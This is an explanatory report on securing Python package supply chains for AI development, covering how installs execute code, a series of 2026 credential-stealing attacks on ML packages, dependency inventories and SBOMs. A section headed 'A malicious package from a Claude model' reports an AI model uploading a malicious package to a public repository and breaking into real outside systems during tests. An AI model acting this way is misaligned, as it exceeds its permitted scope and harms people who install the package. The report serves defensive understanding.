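# Securing the software supply chain for AI development: vetting packages, building internal mirrors and funding open-source security

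## How open-source code reaches an AI developer's machines

Software supply chain security means protecting the code an organisation gets from outsiders, from when its authors write it until it runs. AI developers use a lot of this code. Most of it is open source, meaning anyone may read, copy and use it. Programmers share it as packages, which are bundles of code with a name and a version number. A registry is a public service that stores packages and lets anyone download them. Python, the main language of AI development, has the Python Package Index (PyPI), and JavaScript has npm. The packages that a piece of software needs are its dependencies. These usually have dependencies of their own, called transitive dependencies.

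Publishing on a registry takes little more than an account. PyPI (2025) counted more than 130,000 new projects and 3.9 million new files that year. By spring 2026, developers were adding 700 to 800 new projects a day, roughly double the 2025 average, according to PyPI's *Incident Report* on two attacks. PyPI's staff do not read every upload before it goes live. They depend largely on outside researchers who scan new uploads and users who report suspicious ones.

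### From a name to running code

An engineer might build a small service that answers questions with a language model on a company's own graphics processors (GPUs). The engineer lists three packages: vLLM, an open-source program for running language models efficiently; transformers, a library for loading models; and openai, a client library that the project's tests use to query the service. The engineer then runs pip, Python's standard installer, or more often an automated job runs it on a blank machine every time somebody changes the code.

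The documentation of pip divides an install into four stages: reading the request, resolving the dependencies, building whatever needs building, and installing the results. Pip makes most of the decisions in the resolving stage, which its *Broad functionality overview* describes as a loop. For each name, pip fetches the registry's page for that name, which lists every file the project has published. It picks one file, downloads it, and extracts the metadata to learn what else the package needs. It adds those names to the list and repeats the process until none are left. Pip matches what the engineer intended to a particular stranger's code only by the spelling of the name.

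When pip chooses a version to install, it takes the newest one that satisfies the constraints. If the machine already has the package, pip normally keeps the installed version unless the user asks for an upgrade. A blank machine has no installed version, so it always gets the newest version allowed. PyPI used download counts during an attack on LiteLLM, a library that gives programs one interface to many model providers, to estimate that 40 to 50% of all LiteLLM installs fetched the latest release.

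The engineer writes few of the version constraints that determine what gets installed. A copy of vLLM's documentation hosted on Mintlify lists eleven packages that vLLM needs on a machine with Nvidia GPUs. Two of them, transformers and openai, are already on the engineer's list, so the three direct dependencies on that list bring in at least nine transitive ones. vLLM's developers fix an exact version for two of the eleven, set an upper limit on one more, and give only a minimum for the other eight. When anyone with publishing rights releases a new version of one of those eight, the project's next clean build installs it without anyone at the company deciding that it should.

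Nine is the minimum, because those nine have dependencies too. Two of the eleven entries also specify "extras", optional add-ons that pull in further packages. The full total depends on the date, the Python version and the hardware. A team can measure its own by running pip with the options `--dry-run`, `--ignore-installed` and `--report`, which together resolve the whole set and write it to a file without installing anything. This is not entirely safe, because resolving can run a package's code.

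### Where a package's code gets to run

Installing a package can run code as well as copy files, though some installs only copy files. According to pip's *Secure installs*, the default behaviour "involves running arbitrary code from distributions". How that happens depends on the form in which the publisher uploaded the package.

A source distribution holds the code as its authors wrote it, along with instructions for building it. To install one, pip has to follow those instructions, which can contain any program. Pip sometimes has to build a package to find out what it depends on, so the build script can run during resolution, before pip has installed anything. Building also needs tools, which are packages too. An October 2025 log from piwheels (2025), a service that builds Python packages for the Raspberry Pi, shows pip collecting a 5-kilobyte source package and then starting a second copy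 of itself to install that package's build dependencies. These build dependencies may not appear in a list of what the finished program needs.

The alternative is a wheel, a package that its publisher has already built. According to the Python Packaging User Guide's *Binary distribution format*, a wheel is a ZIP archive with no setup script, and an installer can install it almost by just unzipping it. The option `--only-binary :all:` makes pip accept wheels and refuse source distributions. *Use “pip install” safely*, on James Bennett's blog B-List, recommends leaving it on until you know you can't. The advice is sensible, and the option stops build scripts from running on the installing machine, but it has no effect on what happens after the files are installed.

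The wheel's contents go into a folder called site-packages, where Python looks for third-party code. Python also looks there for startup files, whose names end in `.pth` and which mainly list additional folders to search. But *PEP 829* (Warsaw, 2026), a proposal to change this mechanism, explains that Python also executes any line in a startup file that begins with "import", including any other code on that line. Python's documentation specifies that this happens at every launch, whether or not the program uses the package. So a wheel can add a startup file to site-packages, and the next Python program launched on that machine will run its code.

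Two releases in the LiteLLM attack differed in what it took to trigger the malicious code. Willison (2026) reported in *Malicious litellm_init.pth in litellm 1.82.8* that version 1.82.7 carried its credential stealer in an ordinary module, so it ran only when a program imported that module. Version 1.82.8 carried it in a startup file, so installing the package was enough.

Python 3.15, released on 9 October 2026, starts to phase out the old mechanism. Packages can now ship a `.start` file that names a function for Python to call at launch. The "import" lines in `.pth` files still work for now, unless a `.start` file with a matching name replaces them, and Warsaw's proposal gives them three years. An auditor will find a named function easier to inspect than a string of code on one line, but the gain is narrow. In its notice accepting *PEP 829*, the Python Steering Council asked Warsaw to acknowledge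 explicitly that the threat of a malicious installed package running code at startup "is unchanged". Launching Python with the `-S` option switches off all startup files, including those with legitimate uses.

A package's code also runs when a program imports it. As the release notes for Python 3.15 describe it, an ordinary import makes Python find the file, read it, compile it and execute all of its top-level code. This happens even if the program never calls any of the package's functions. Version 3.15 also adds "lazy" imports, which delay loading until the program first uses the imported name, so that programs start faster. A lazily imported package that the program never uses will not run by this route, but one that it does use will run as before.

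Each wheel includes a list of its files, with a hash for nearly every one. A hash is a short fingerprint that changes if the file changes. Installers check the files against the list, which catches damaged archives but not malicious ones, because whoever builds the wheel also writes the list.

### How malicious code gets into a package

To exploit any of this, an attacker has to get a package installed. A typosquat is a malicious package whose name resembles a popular one's, so someone who mistypes or misremembers the popular name may install it by mistake. In dependency confusion, the attacker publishes a public package with the same name as one that an organisation hosts elsewhere, and an installer that searches both places may choose the attacker's. Both attacks depend on the victim installing the wrong package, so checking names and sources carefully can prevent them.

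Attackers can also get malicious code into the package a developer meant to install. One way is to take over the account of a maintainer, a person with the right to change a project's code or publish its releases. Attackers can do this by phishing, or they can steal a publishing token, the secret string that lets its holder upload releases. They can also compromise the release pipeline, the automated jobs that test, build and publish a project. If a pipeline pastes outsiders' text, such as the title of a proposed change, into its commands, an outsider can include a command of their own in that text. Finally, a maintainer can turn malicious, or may have spent years earning trust in order to add malicious code. Account security doesn't prevent this, because the maintainer is using their own account.

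Most malware on PyPI still arrives as new packages, according to PyPI's engineers. The 2026 attacks worried them because the malware was in packages already in wide use, and because such attacks spread from one package to another. The malicious release steals tokens from the developers who install it. Some of those developers maintain packages too, and the attacker uses their tokens to publish the next malicious release. A company that publishes its own open-source libraries is therefore a target, and an attacker could use it to reach everyone who uses those libraries.

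Confusing malicious releases with vulnerabilities leads to bad policy, because they call for opposite responses. A malicious release is a version built to do harm, while a vulnerability is a mistake in code written in good faith, which does nothing until an attacker finds a way to exploit it. The danger from a vulnerability lies in the old version and tends to grow once the fix is public, because the fix shows attackers where the flaw was, so it is safer to update quickly. A malicious release is most dangerous when it is newest, before anyone has examined it, so it is safer to wait before installing a new version. In 2025, PyPI dealt with 66% of malware reports within four hours and 92% within a day.

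A team that installs every update immediately gets fixes early, but it also gets malicious releases. Delaying every update by a month avoids most malicious releases but leaves the team running code with publicly known vulnerabilities. PyPI's engineers advise a short delay on new releases in general, with an exception for security fixes. A person or tool then has to decide which releases are security fixes.

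### What is different about machine learning

All of this applies to any Python shop. Machine-learning teams have it harder in several ways, and vLLM happens to illustrate most of them.

Much of the code is compiled. Software that runs on GPUs uses CUDA, Nvidia's platform for general computation on its chips, or ROCm, the AMD counterpart, and the parts that do the heavy arithmetic ship as machine code. A reviewer can open a wheel of pure Python and read it. Zahlman points out in *Python packaging* that this is not possible with a compiled library, and that even if the wheel includes the original source files, the reader cannot verify that the machine code came from them. Building from source would solve this problem, but it means running the build scripts that installing a wheel avoids. Sometimes there is no alternative to building from source. vLLM's installation guide warns that its ROCm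 binaries may not work with other builds of ROCm or of PyTorch, the library underneath most AI software, and tells anyone who needs a different combination to compile vLLM themselves.

Hardware variants also spread the packages over several servers. The guide's pip command for CUDA 12.9 uses the option `--extra-index-url` to add the PyTorch project's own package index to the search. Pip's developers call this option unsafe for fetching packages that the main registry lacks, because it allows dependency confusion. The vLLM developers recommend a different installer, uv, which detects the GPU driver and selects the matching PyTorch index. vLLM's *Previous Releases* uses another index of prebuilt wheels, which doesn't offer every CUDA version for every release. If a team is tied to a particular driver, its hardware may determine which versions it can run more than its security policy does.

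Unfinished software also gets in easily. Many machine-learning projects publish nightly builds, which an automated job produces each day from whatever state the code is in, and researchers install them to get new features early. By default, pip ignores pre-release versions of a package unless the version requirement for that package mentions one. vLLM, for example, requires Nvidia's `nvidia-cutlass-dsl` at version 4.4.0.dev1 or later. The `.dev1` suffix makes development versions of that library eligible for installation in the example project, even though its engineer didn't ask for them.

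AI packages also change quickly, and upgrading one can force an upgrade of another. vLLM (2026) reached version 0.21.0 on 15 May 2026, still short of the 1.0 that by convention signals a settled design. The 0.9 series of vLLM required a transformers version below 4.54.0, while the dependency list above requires at least 4.56.0. A team that wants the newer vLLM therefore has to install a newer transformers too, even if it would have preferred to wait before adopting that release.

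AI developers' machines differ from others mostly in what an intruder can find on them. A package's code normally runs with the permissions of the user who launched it, so it can read whatever that user can. Willison's list of what the LiteLLM malware collected includes login keys for other servers, credentials for Amazon's and Microsoft's clouds, settings for clusters and containers, database passwords and command histories. An AI developer's machine often also holds keys for paid model providers, which an attacker can use at the developer's expense or resell, and has access to training data. It may also hold model weights, the files of learned numbers that can represent most of what a training run cost. A company can disable a stolen key by changing it, but has no similar way to take back a copy of its weights.

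## Attacks on machine-learning packages from 2022 to 2026

Most known attackers of machine-learning packages have tried to steal credentials like these. The table lists the main incidents. It includes the break-in at Trivy, a security scanner, because that led to the attacks on LiteLLM and on telnyx, the Python library of a communications company. The exposure window is the time from a malicious release's upload to its removal or quarantine. During quarantine, the registry blocks installation while staff examine the release. A dash marks a missing detail.

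| Date | Package | Route of entry | Exposure window | Known downloads | What the malware took or did |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| December 2022 | torchtriton | Dependency confusion | 25 to 30 December | – | Login keys and other files from users' home folders |
| December 2024 | Ultralytics | Release pipeline | – | – | Mined cryptocurrency |
| 19 March 2026 | Trivy 0.69.4 and its GitHub add-ons | Stolen credential that nobody had revoked | – | – | Credentials from release pipelines |
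| 24 March 2026 | LiteLLM 1.82.7 and 1.82.8 | Publishing token stolen through Trivy | 2 h 32 min (disputed) | Over 119,000 | Cloud keys, login keys, database passwords |
| March 2026 | telnyx | Publishing token exposed through Trivy | 3 h 42 min | – | Credentials and files |
| April 2026 | PyTorch Lightning | – | – | – | – |
| 11 May 2026 | mistralai 2.4.6 | Upload of a version that Mistral AI never released | – | – | Opened a backdoor |
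| 23 September 2026 | MemoryOS 2.0.34 and a related npm plugin | Publishing tokens captured in the release pipeline | – | – | Registry tokens, cloud keys, possibly users' prompts |
| October 2026 | Tensorlake's npm library 0.5.144 | – | – | – | Credentials |
| 17 November 2026 | agent-framework 1.26.1 and 1.26.2 | Unconfirmed | 45 to 55 min | – | Azure and pipeline credentials |

The two earliest incidents were isolated. In 2022, somebody registered the name torchtriton on PyPI, copying the name of a package that the PyTorch project hosted on its own index. In 2024, attackers inserted a cryptocurrency miner into Ultralytics, a computer-vision library. In 2026, attackers began using what was stolen in one attack to carry out the next theft.

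### From Trivy to LiteLLM

Trivy searches code and containers for known vulnerabilities, and many projects run it automatically in their release pipelines. On 19 March 2026, a criminal group known as TeamPCP took over Trivy's releases. OpenSourceMalware's *TeamPCP Supply Chain Campaign* (2026) traces the campaign to a single unrevoked credential that the group had stolen from Trivy's pipeline. According to NopalCyber's *TeamPCP Supply Chain Compromise* (2026), Trivy's maintainers had already replaced some of their credentials, but not all.

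TeamPCP published a malicious Trivy release, version 0.69.4, and tampered with older versions of Trivy's add-ons. The code-hosting site GitHub lets pipelines fetch an add-on by its tag, a label that points to one state of the code. Anyone with write access can make a tag point to a different state. The attackers moved 76 of the 77 version tags of trivy-action, the add-on that runs Trivy, and all seven tags of setup-trivy, which installs it. A project that requested an old version by its tag could therefore receive the malicious code instead.

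LiteLLM ran Trivy in its own pipeline. The company's chief executive and chief technology officer, Dholakia and Jaff (2026), in *Security Townhall Updates*, listed three weaknesses that let a compromised scanner do so much damage:

- The pipeline didn't fix a version of Trivy, so it picked up the malicious one.
- Tests, scans and publishing all shared one environment on CircleCI, a service that runs such jobs.
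- The credentials for publishing to PyPI and to two container registries sat in that environment as fixed values, where any step could read them.

A scanner does not need any of those credentials. Trivy read them during a scan, which gave the attackers a working publishing token. If LiteLLM had kept the scan separate from the publishing step, the malicious scanner could not have stolen the token.

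At 10:39 UTC on 24 March, five days after the Trivy break-in, the attackers uploaded LiteLLM 1.82.7 directly to PyPI, followed soon afterwards by version 1.82.8. The project's code on GitHub stayed clean, so users who read it before installing would have found nothing wrong. LiteLLM's *Security Update* (2026) reports that the malware encrypted the data it collected and sent it to models.litellm.cloud, a lookalike address that didn't belong to the project.

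Some of the people affected had not installed LiteLLM themselves. Agent frameworks and other AI tools install it as a transitive dependency, and any that accepted the newest version could bring in the malware. Users of LiteLLM's official container image were not affected, because its builders had pinned the versions of the packages inside.

A bug helped to expose the credential stealer, which would otherwise have been much harder to notice. The startup file in version 1.82.8 launched another copy of Python, which ran the same file and launched a further copy, until the machine ran out of memory and crashed.

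The attackers also advertised their plans on the messaging service Telegram. Boost Security's *TeamPCP Compromises LiteLLM* describes how Adnan Khan, a researcher watching the group's channel, saw it promise another large supply chain attack that morning. A second message hinted at a GitHub project with more than 35,000 stars, which are bookmarks that roughly indicate popularity. Another researcher, Rami McCarthy, worked out that the target was LiteLLM and published details of the malicious startup file within hours.

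### How long the LiteLLM releases were available

LiteLLM says that PyPI quarantined the releases after about 40 minutes. PyPI gives 2 hours and 32 minutes, nearly four times as long, and breaks the period into two stages. The first user report arrived 1 hour and 19 minutes after the upload, and the quarantine followed 1 hour and 12 minutes after that. (The two stages add up to a minute less than the total, presumably through rounding.)

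PyPI's figure is better documented because PyPI received the reports and imposed the quarantine, so it has records of both, while LiteLLM gives only a round number. If PyPI counted from the same 10:39 upload, the first report arrived just before noon, about 40 minutes after LiteLLM's window would have ended.

The download count also fits the longer window better. PyPI counted more than 119,000 downloads of the malicious versions during the attack. Over 40 minutes, that would be almost 3,000 a minute, well above the 1,700 or so installs a minute that LiteLLM normally gets across all its versions. Over 2 hours and 32 minutes, it would be about 780 a minute, which is plausible for the share of users who install the newest release.

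According to PyPI, the quarantine began at about 13:11 UTC. LiteLLM published two scripts, written by members of its community, that search a company's pipeline jobs for the malicious versions. As published, both ignore jobs that started after 12:44 UTC, so they would miss any that started in the 27 minutes before the quarantine. In the same notice, LiteLLM tells anyone who installed or upgraded the package between 10:39 and 16:00 UTC to treat themselves as possibly affected. The project and PyPI had deleted the packages by 16:00. A company that still has its logs should search the whole period from 10:39 to 16:00.

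### The telnyx release and the repairs

PyPI's engineers attribute the malicious telnyx release to the same exposure of tokens through Trivy. It stayed available for 3 hours and 42 minutes, longer than the LiteLLM releases, even though its quarantine was automatic. PyPI gives extra weight to reports from a pool of trusted researchers, and enough weight triggers a quarantine without waiting for an administrator. The first report on telnyx took 1 hour and 45 minutes to arrive, and the quarantine came 1 hour and 57 minutes later. The time from first report to quarantine was 45 minutes shorter for LiteLLM, which drew 13 reports from users. Two cases are too few to show whether automatic quarantine is faster, but it still depends on people finding and reporting the malware.

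LiteLLM stopped all releases while it investigated. It replaced its credentials and hired Mandiant, Google's incident-response company, to examine the break-in. It also checked the 20 PyPI releases before the attack against the code on GitHub and found them clean. On 30 March it published version 1.83.0 from a rebuilt pipeline that kept its stages apart. Both LiteLLM and telnyx adopted Trusted Publishing, which lets a registry accept uploads from a named release pipeline using short-lived credentials instead of a stored token. This removes the kind of long-lived token that the attackers had used, but LiteLLM had a second incident in October 2026.

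### PyTorch Lightning and mistralai

In April 2026 attackers compromised PyTorch Lightning, a library that handles the routine parts of training a model. The next large wave came on 11 May. According to LiteLLM, researchers at the security company Aikido found malicious versions of more than 170 npm packages and two PyPI packages, and named the campaign "Mini Shai-Hulud". Shai-Hulud is a worm, malware that spreads copies of itself, in this case through stolen publishing rights.

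One of the two PyPI packages was mistralai, the client library of the French AI company Mistral AI. LiteLLM's *Security Update* on the attack reports that TeamPCP published version 2.4.6, which Mistral AI had never released, with a backdoor that ran when a program imported the library. LiteLLM wrote the notice to reassure its own users. Its software could not trigger the backdoor because it reaches Mistral's models with ordinary web requests and never imports mistralai.

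### The September worm

MemTensor develops MemOS, an open-source framework that gives language models and AI agents memory. *MemTensor npm and PyPI Packages Compromised in Credential-Stealing Supply Chain Attack* (Zanki, 2026) reported on 23 September that attackers had put malware into the company's Python package, MemoryOS, and into its npm plugin for OpenClaw, an AI agent. The uploads ran from 02:23 to 05:55 UTC, according to *首波AI代理記憶體供應鏈攻擊現蹤 npm與PyPI平台遭蠕蟲入侵* (林, 2026). Three malicious versions of the plugin alternated with two clean ones, and 林 suggests that the attackers were refining their malware between attempts.

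The malware did not run during installation. It ran in the plugin when OpenClaw started and whenever the agent retrieved something from memory, and in MemoryOS when a program imported the library. Antipov (2026), in *Один червь одновременно захватил npm и PyPI*, points out that npm's `--ignore-scripts` option, which stops packages from running scripts at installation, did not block it. A team that examined only the installation scripts could also have missed it.

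The malware searched for npm and PyPI tokens, cloud keys, login keys and tokens for Hugging Face, the main public site for sharing models. Unlike ordinary credential stealers, it also had access to users' prompts, because the plugin passed it the current prompt each time the agent consulted its memory, as 林 describes. Prompts to a work assistant can contain source code, customer records or unpublished plans, and a company can't take these back once they are stolen, just as it can't take back stolen model weights.

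According to a reconstruction by the security company SafeDep, relayed by Antipov, the attackers added code to MemTensor's own release jobs that captured the npm and PyPI tokens just before publication. They made the changes outside the main branch, the official line of the project's code. 林 reports that the changes came through a maintainer's GitHub account, but it remained unconfirmed how the attackers got permission to make them.

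The attackers captured both the npm and PyPI tokens in one company's pipeline, so they did not need a worm to move from one registry to the other. The malware did contain functions for publishing infected packages to both registries with stolen tokens, and some coverage described the attack as a single worm taking over both at once. By 28 September, however, researchers had confirmed no infected packages beyond MemTensor's two.

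Endor Labs' *Trojanized @7nohe/openapi-react-query-codegen Adds PyPI to a Self-Replicating npm Worm* describes earlier malware built to republish itself on npm, PyPI and RubyGems, the registry for the Ruby language. SC Media covered another npm worm that tried to spread to PyPI. A company that publishes in several languages should therefore assume that a break-in at one registry threatens its packages on the others, particularly if one pipeline holds all the tokens.

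The following month, attackers again compromised an AI company's npm package. Socket's *TensorLake npm SDK Compromised in ChainDrop Shai-Hulud Credential-Stealing Attack* (2026) identified credential-stealing malware in version 0.5.144 of Tensorlake's library.

### Microsoft's agent-framework

At 20:35 UTC on 17 November 2026, somebody uploaded a malicious version of agent-framework, Microsoft's package for building AI agents. A second followed 33 minutes later. Both used a startup file, as LiteLLM 1.82.8 had.

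*Microsoft agent-framework Compromised* (Read, 2026), an analysis from the cloud security company Wiz, found several signs that the first upload had bypassed Microsoft's release process. The project's GitHub repository had no release with that number, and its main branch did not contain the malicious code. Microsoft normally publishes a wheel, a source distribution and a matching version of a companion package, agent-framework-core. This time there was only a wheel, and it still required the previous version of agent-framework-core. Anyone can check for a missing release or file without reading code, and similar checks would have raised questions about mistralai 2.4.6.

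How the attackers got in remains unclear. Microsoft had given no explanation by 22 November, according to KBY Technologies' *Microsoft agent-framework PyPI Package Hijacked* (2026). Earlier in 2026, attackers had used a stolen PyPI token to compromise another Microsoft Python package, durabletask, but Wiz did not connect the two incidents.

The malware focused on Azure, Microsoft's cloud, and on the services that run release pipelines. It stole stored passwords and keys and also requested new credentials. Instead of storing a cloud password, many pipelines now request a short-lived token that proves which job is running, which they exchange for cloud access. Short-lived credentials limit how long a thief can use what was stolen, but malware running inside the job can request new ones.

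The exposure window lasted 45 to 55 minutes, depending on the source. Aikido's *Two malicious agent-framework releases hit PyPI in 33 minutes* puts its end at roughly 21:20 UTC, while Wiz says both versions were gone by 21:30.

The malware sent what it found to webhook.site, a public service for inspecting web requests. The attackers used the free tier, which stops recording after 100 requests, and Wiz confirmed that they captured at most 50 requests.

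The package normally gets about 41,000 downloads a week. At that rate, people would have downloaded it roughly 180 to 220 times while the malicious versions were available. The actual number may have been higher because the attack happened during the American working day. The 50 captured requests may have come from fewer than 50 victims, because the malware could run again each time Python started on the same machine. The number of organisations that lost credentials may therefore be a small fraction of the downloads, although one captured request could contain working keys to several systems.

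### A malicious package from a Claude model

People were behind the malicious releases described so far, whether they uploaded the packages themselves or let a worm do it. In September 2026 Anthropic disclosed that its AI model Claude Mythos 5 had uploaded a malicious package to a public software repository during a cybersecurity test. Claude had been told in its instructions that it was working in a simulation, but a misconfiguration had connected the test to the internet. This was one of four incidents in which Claude models broke into real outside systems during such tests.

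Anthropic judged the behaviour misaligned, meaning that it went against the developers' intentions. In its assessment, the models discounted evidence that their surroundings were real and pursued their tasks recklessly. It found no attempt at concealment.

The intentions behind such a package make little difference to someone who installs it. But anyone who runs security tests with AI agents could become a source of malicious packages. Blocking the test machines' access to public registries can prevent uploads, provided that somebody checks the block before the test begins, whereas telling the agents that the test is a simulation cannot.

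### Harm downstream and the arrests

Estimates of the harm from TeamPCP's campaign vary widely. Martin (2026), in *Australia charges two men for TeamPCP supply-chain hacking spree*, reports early fears that the LiteLLM attack alone might have affected tens of thousands of corporate environments. Australian police later estimated that over the whole campaign the hackers had compromised more than 1,000 organisations, exposed over half a million credentials and stolen at least 300 gigabytes of data. The police put the cost of repairs worldwide in the hundreds of millions of dollars. The FBI was more cautious, describing more than a thousand organisations as "potentially compromised".

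Krebs (2026), in *Two Alleged ‘TeamPCP’ Hackers Arrested in Australia*, gives a higher figure, citing an analysis by the security company CloudSEK as finding that the LiteLLM attack harvested secrets from more than 2,500 organisations. CloudSEK's *TeamPCP Campaign Timeline* (2026) uses more cautious wording, reporting "evidence from" more than 2,500 organisations and about 434,000 "potentially exposed" pipelines. A pipeline that could have run the malware did not necessarily run it, so the 434,000 is best read as the number of pipelines that need checking. A stolen credential may also have expired before anybody tried it.

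Martin lists the European Commission and GitHub among the campaign's victims. Krebs reports that a GitHub developer installed a code extension containing TeamPCP's malware, and that the group then claimed to have compromised at least 3,800 code repositories. Restricting which Python packages employees can install would not by itself have stopped this attack, because the malware came in an extension. *Shai-Hulud hackers* (Cluley, 2026) names OpenAI as another victim. The campaign also targeted general developer tools such as TanStack, so these cases don't measure the harm done by machine-learning packages alone.

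After the thefts, some of the compromised businesses faced extortion demands, according to a July FBI advisory cited by Reuters in *Australian police arrest two men accused of widespread open-source software hacking* (Vicens, 2026).

Police in Western Australia charged two men, aged 21 and 23, on 26 August 2026. The men face 14 charges between them, and police allege that both were "principal participants" in TeamPCP and were paid in cryptocurrency. American prosecutors announced an indictment of the younger man the next day. The allegations are unproven, and the Australian charges don't publicly identify any software project, according to The CyberSec Guru's *Two Alleged TeamPCP Hackers Charged in Australia*, so they don't establish who published the malicious LiteLLM releases.

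The arrests are unlikely to end attacks of this kind, and the MemTensor, Tensorlake and agent-framework attacks all came after them. Austin Larsen, an analyst at Google's threat intelligence group, described TeamPCP to Krebs as "a peer community of individually-skilled actors" without a single operator. In May the source code of the third version of Shai-Hulud appeared online. TeamPCP then offered $1,000 to whoever carried out the largest supply chain attack with it, and said it would buy useful access from the participants. Since other people now have the worm's code, its presence in a new attack is weak evidence of who was responsible.

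### Counting attacks

Most of what the public knows about these attacks comes from companies that sell protection against them. Socket and Endor Labs sell firewalls that block malicious packages, and Aikido sells malware detection. Aikido's report on the agent-framework attack tells readers how to create an account with the company. Other researchers can check the report's file names and version numbers against copies of the package, so Aikido's commercial interest is no reason to distrust them. Vendors' totals deserve more caution, because vendors benefit from large totals and decide what to count.

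The number of attacks can vary greatly with the unit counted. The May wave counts as more than 170 attacks by package, or one by campaign. The MemTensor attack involved one company, two packages and four malicious versions. In a total of malicious packages, a typosquat that nobody installed counts as much as LiteLLM. A registry can use such a total to plan its staffing, but a company can learn little about its own risk from it without some measure of how many people installed each package.

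Download counts are an imperfect measure of the number of victims. An automated job may download the same package hundreds of times a day for one company, and security researchers download malicious releases to study them. But a company may also download a package once, keep a copy on its own server and install it on a thousand machines. PyPI's 119,000 downloads of LiteLLM therefore can't be converted into a number of victims. The closest figure to a direct count is the 50 requests in the agent-framework case, which Wiz could confirm only because the attackers had used a public service with known limits.

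It is also unclear whether attackers single out AI packages. 林 cites security specialists who argue that these packages make good targets because AI projects hold many credentials, their developers have given too little thought to dependency risks, and prompts contain sensitive data. These are motives for an attack, but they don't show how often attackers act on them. TeamPCP scored its contest by weekly and monthly downloads, which rewarded popularity in any field, and LiteLLM was extremely popular. Finding out would require comparing how often attackers compromised AI packages and other packages with similar download numbers and release habits. Case reports can't answer the question because they cover only packages that somebody has attacked.

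Attacks that nobody noticed are missing from every count. The attackers who compromised LiteLLM crashed their victims' machines and announced their plans on Telegram. In 2024 an engineer found the backdoor in xz, a widely used compression tool, after investigating logins that took half a second too long. More careful attackers may have left no such clues. The known exposure windows are probably shorter than those of attacks overall, because an undetected malicious release has no end time to record.

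## Listing dependencies and deciding which to admit

When PyPI quarantined LiteLLM in March 2026, companies that used Python had to find out whether and where they had installed a malicious version. They needed an inventory of every installed package, because LiteLLM is often installed as a transitive dependency and so might not be on the list of packages their engineers had requested. A team also needs an inventory before it sets rules for new packages, since those rules don't affect packages that are already running.

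### Building the inventory

Lockfiles are the easiest place to start. A lockfile fixes the exact version and hash of every dependency, so a script can collect the lockfiles from all of a company's repositories and load them into one database. This database shows what each project should install, but it leaves out packages that a researcher added by hand, the build dependencies that pip fetches to compile a source distribution, and any project without a lockfile.

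Container images contain the packages that were actually installed, and scanners such as Syft list the Python and operating-system packages they recognise in an image. On running machines, the command `pip inspect` lists the packages in one Python environment. A researcher's machine may have dozens of environments, so a script that inventories the machine has to search the disk for them. If a package is on a machine but in no lockfile, someone should find out how it got there.

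The inventory also has to cover past installations. The malicious LiteLLM releases were available for about two and a half hours, and a pipeline job may last ten minutes. A weekly scan would miss a job that installed version 1.82.8, had its credentials stolen and shut down. Each job should therefore save a list of the versions it installed, with the time, somewhere that remains available after the job ends.

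Dependencies are usually listed in a software bill of materials (SBOM), a machine-readable list of the components in a piece of software. An entry typically gives a component's name, version and hash, plus an identifier that scanners use to look it up in vulnerability databases. An SBOM doesn't show that the components are safe. An accurate one for a machine infected by LiteLLM 1.82.8 would have listed that release like any other component.

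Many SBOMs are also incomplete, particularly for compiled code. A wheel's metadata lists the other Python packages it needs, but the wheel may contain copies of C or Rust libraries that the metadata omits. These are called "phantom dependencies", a term that Larson (2025), the security developer-in-residence at the Python Software Foundation, traces to a 2023 report by Endor Labs. The wheel for the image library Pillow contained 16 compiled libraries, and Socket quotes Larson as finding that the common scanners Syft and Grype detected none of them.

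Larson wrote PEP 770, a standard for including SBOMs inside a Python package's wheel. In the public discussion of *PEP 770*, Larson explains that a project's maintainers can write an SBOM by hand, the build tool can generate one, or a tool that later copies libraries into the wheel can add its own. Syft can read the embedded SBOMs, according to a test Larson reported in the *SBOMs for Python packages project* thread. Larson's *PEP 770 was accepted in April, what's happened since?* reports that more than 300 projects on PyPI had adopted the standard within months of its acceptance. Larson's *PSF Security Engineer Update (PyCon US 2026)* lists Pillow, pandas and cryptography among the adopters by June 2026. Most packages still have no embedded SBOM, so a wheel without one may still contain bundled libraries.

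Larson's *Phantom Dependencies* (2025) describes a simple way to test whether a scanner can detect a given kind of component. The tester edits an SBOM, changing one component's version and identifiers to those of a release with a known vulnerability, and scans it again. If no warning appears, the scanner can't be relied on for that kind of software. Larson recommends Grype for projects with compiled parts, and pip-audit only for pure Python projects.

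### Tools that never ship with the product

An SBOM normally lists what is in the finished software, but not the tools that built it. One participant in the *PEP 770* discussion argued for recording compilers and similar tools too, in case an attacker compromises one, and asked whether that was outside the standard's scope. An AI developer's own inventory should include these tools.

An SBOM of LiteLLM would not have listed Trivy, the compromised scanner that led to the LiteLLM attack, because nobody who installed LiteLLM received a copy of Trivy. But Trivy ran in the same pipeline as the token used to publish LiteLLM. Korolevski and Polkovnychenko (2026) report in *Popular litellm Python package is the latest victim* that the same attack reached KICS, another security scanner, whose pipeline also ran Trivy.

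Editor extensions and agent add-ons belong on the list for the same reason. GitHub's break-in began with an extension on one developer's machine, and MemTensor's plugin received the prompts of anyone who used it. Pip doesn't record either kind. A team has to find them in the editors, the agents' configuration files and the pipeline definitions, and should note which credentials each one can read.

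### Deciding how much protection is enough

No company can examine every package equally closely. A scale from the research organisation RAND helps companies decide where to focus. *Securing AI Model Weights* (RAND, 2024) defines five security levels by the kind of attacker a system should withstand. It lists measures for each level, based on written sources and interviews with 32 experts. Each level includes everything in the levels below it.

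| Level | Attackers it should usually stop | Main measures for outside software |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Amateurs and crude mass attacks | Check the reputation of important software and compare it with alternatives |
| 2 | Professionals making opportunistic or moderate efforts | Have the security team review every new supplier |
| 3 | Criminal syndicates and insiders | Track all installed software; hold suppliers whose code could reach sensitive material to the company's own standard |
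| 4 | Standard operations by leading state groups | Run only approved applications; verify how all software was built, including every dependency |
| 5 | Top-priority operations by the most capable states | Use only software built in-house or by an extremely reliable source |

The attacks of 2026 show that the bottom of this scale is weak. Trivy and LiteLLM were both popular and well regarded, so they would have passed a reputation check. RAND also leaves the software inventory until level 3, but a company that aims only for level 2 needs one too. Level 2 is meant to cover capable groups when they attack without a particular target, and TeamPCP, which had the skills of a level 3 attacker, stole from whoever installed an affected package.

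RAND expected that popular machine-learning platforms would fail the strict review at level 4 because they have so many dependencies, and that securing or replacing those dependencies would take very significant effort. Keeping most packages away from the weights is less work. RAND already asks for this at level 3, where code that touches the weights should use as little external code as possible, all of it well established.

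These levels rest on expert judgement, and nobody has tested them against real attacks. The experts largely agreed about levels 1 and 2 but disagreed deeply about the top levels. Some thought level 3 would be enough against everyone, while others thought nothing would seriously hinder the most capable states. The commentary *Closing the AI Security Gap* puts the leading AI companies at roughly level 3 in 2026, but this is one commentator's estimate.

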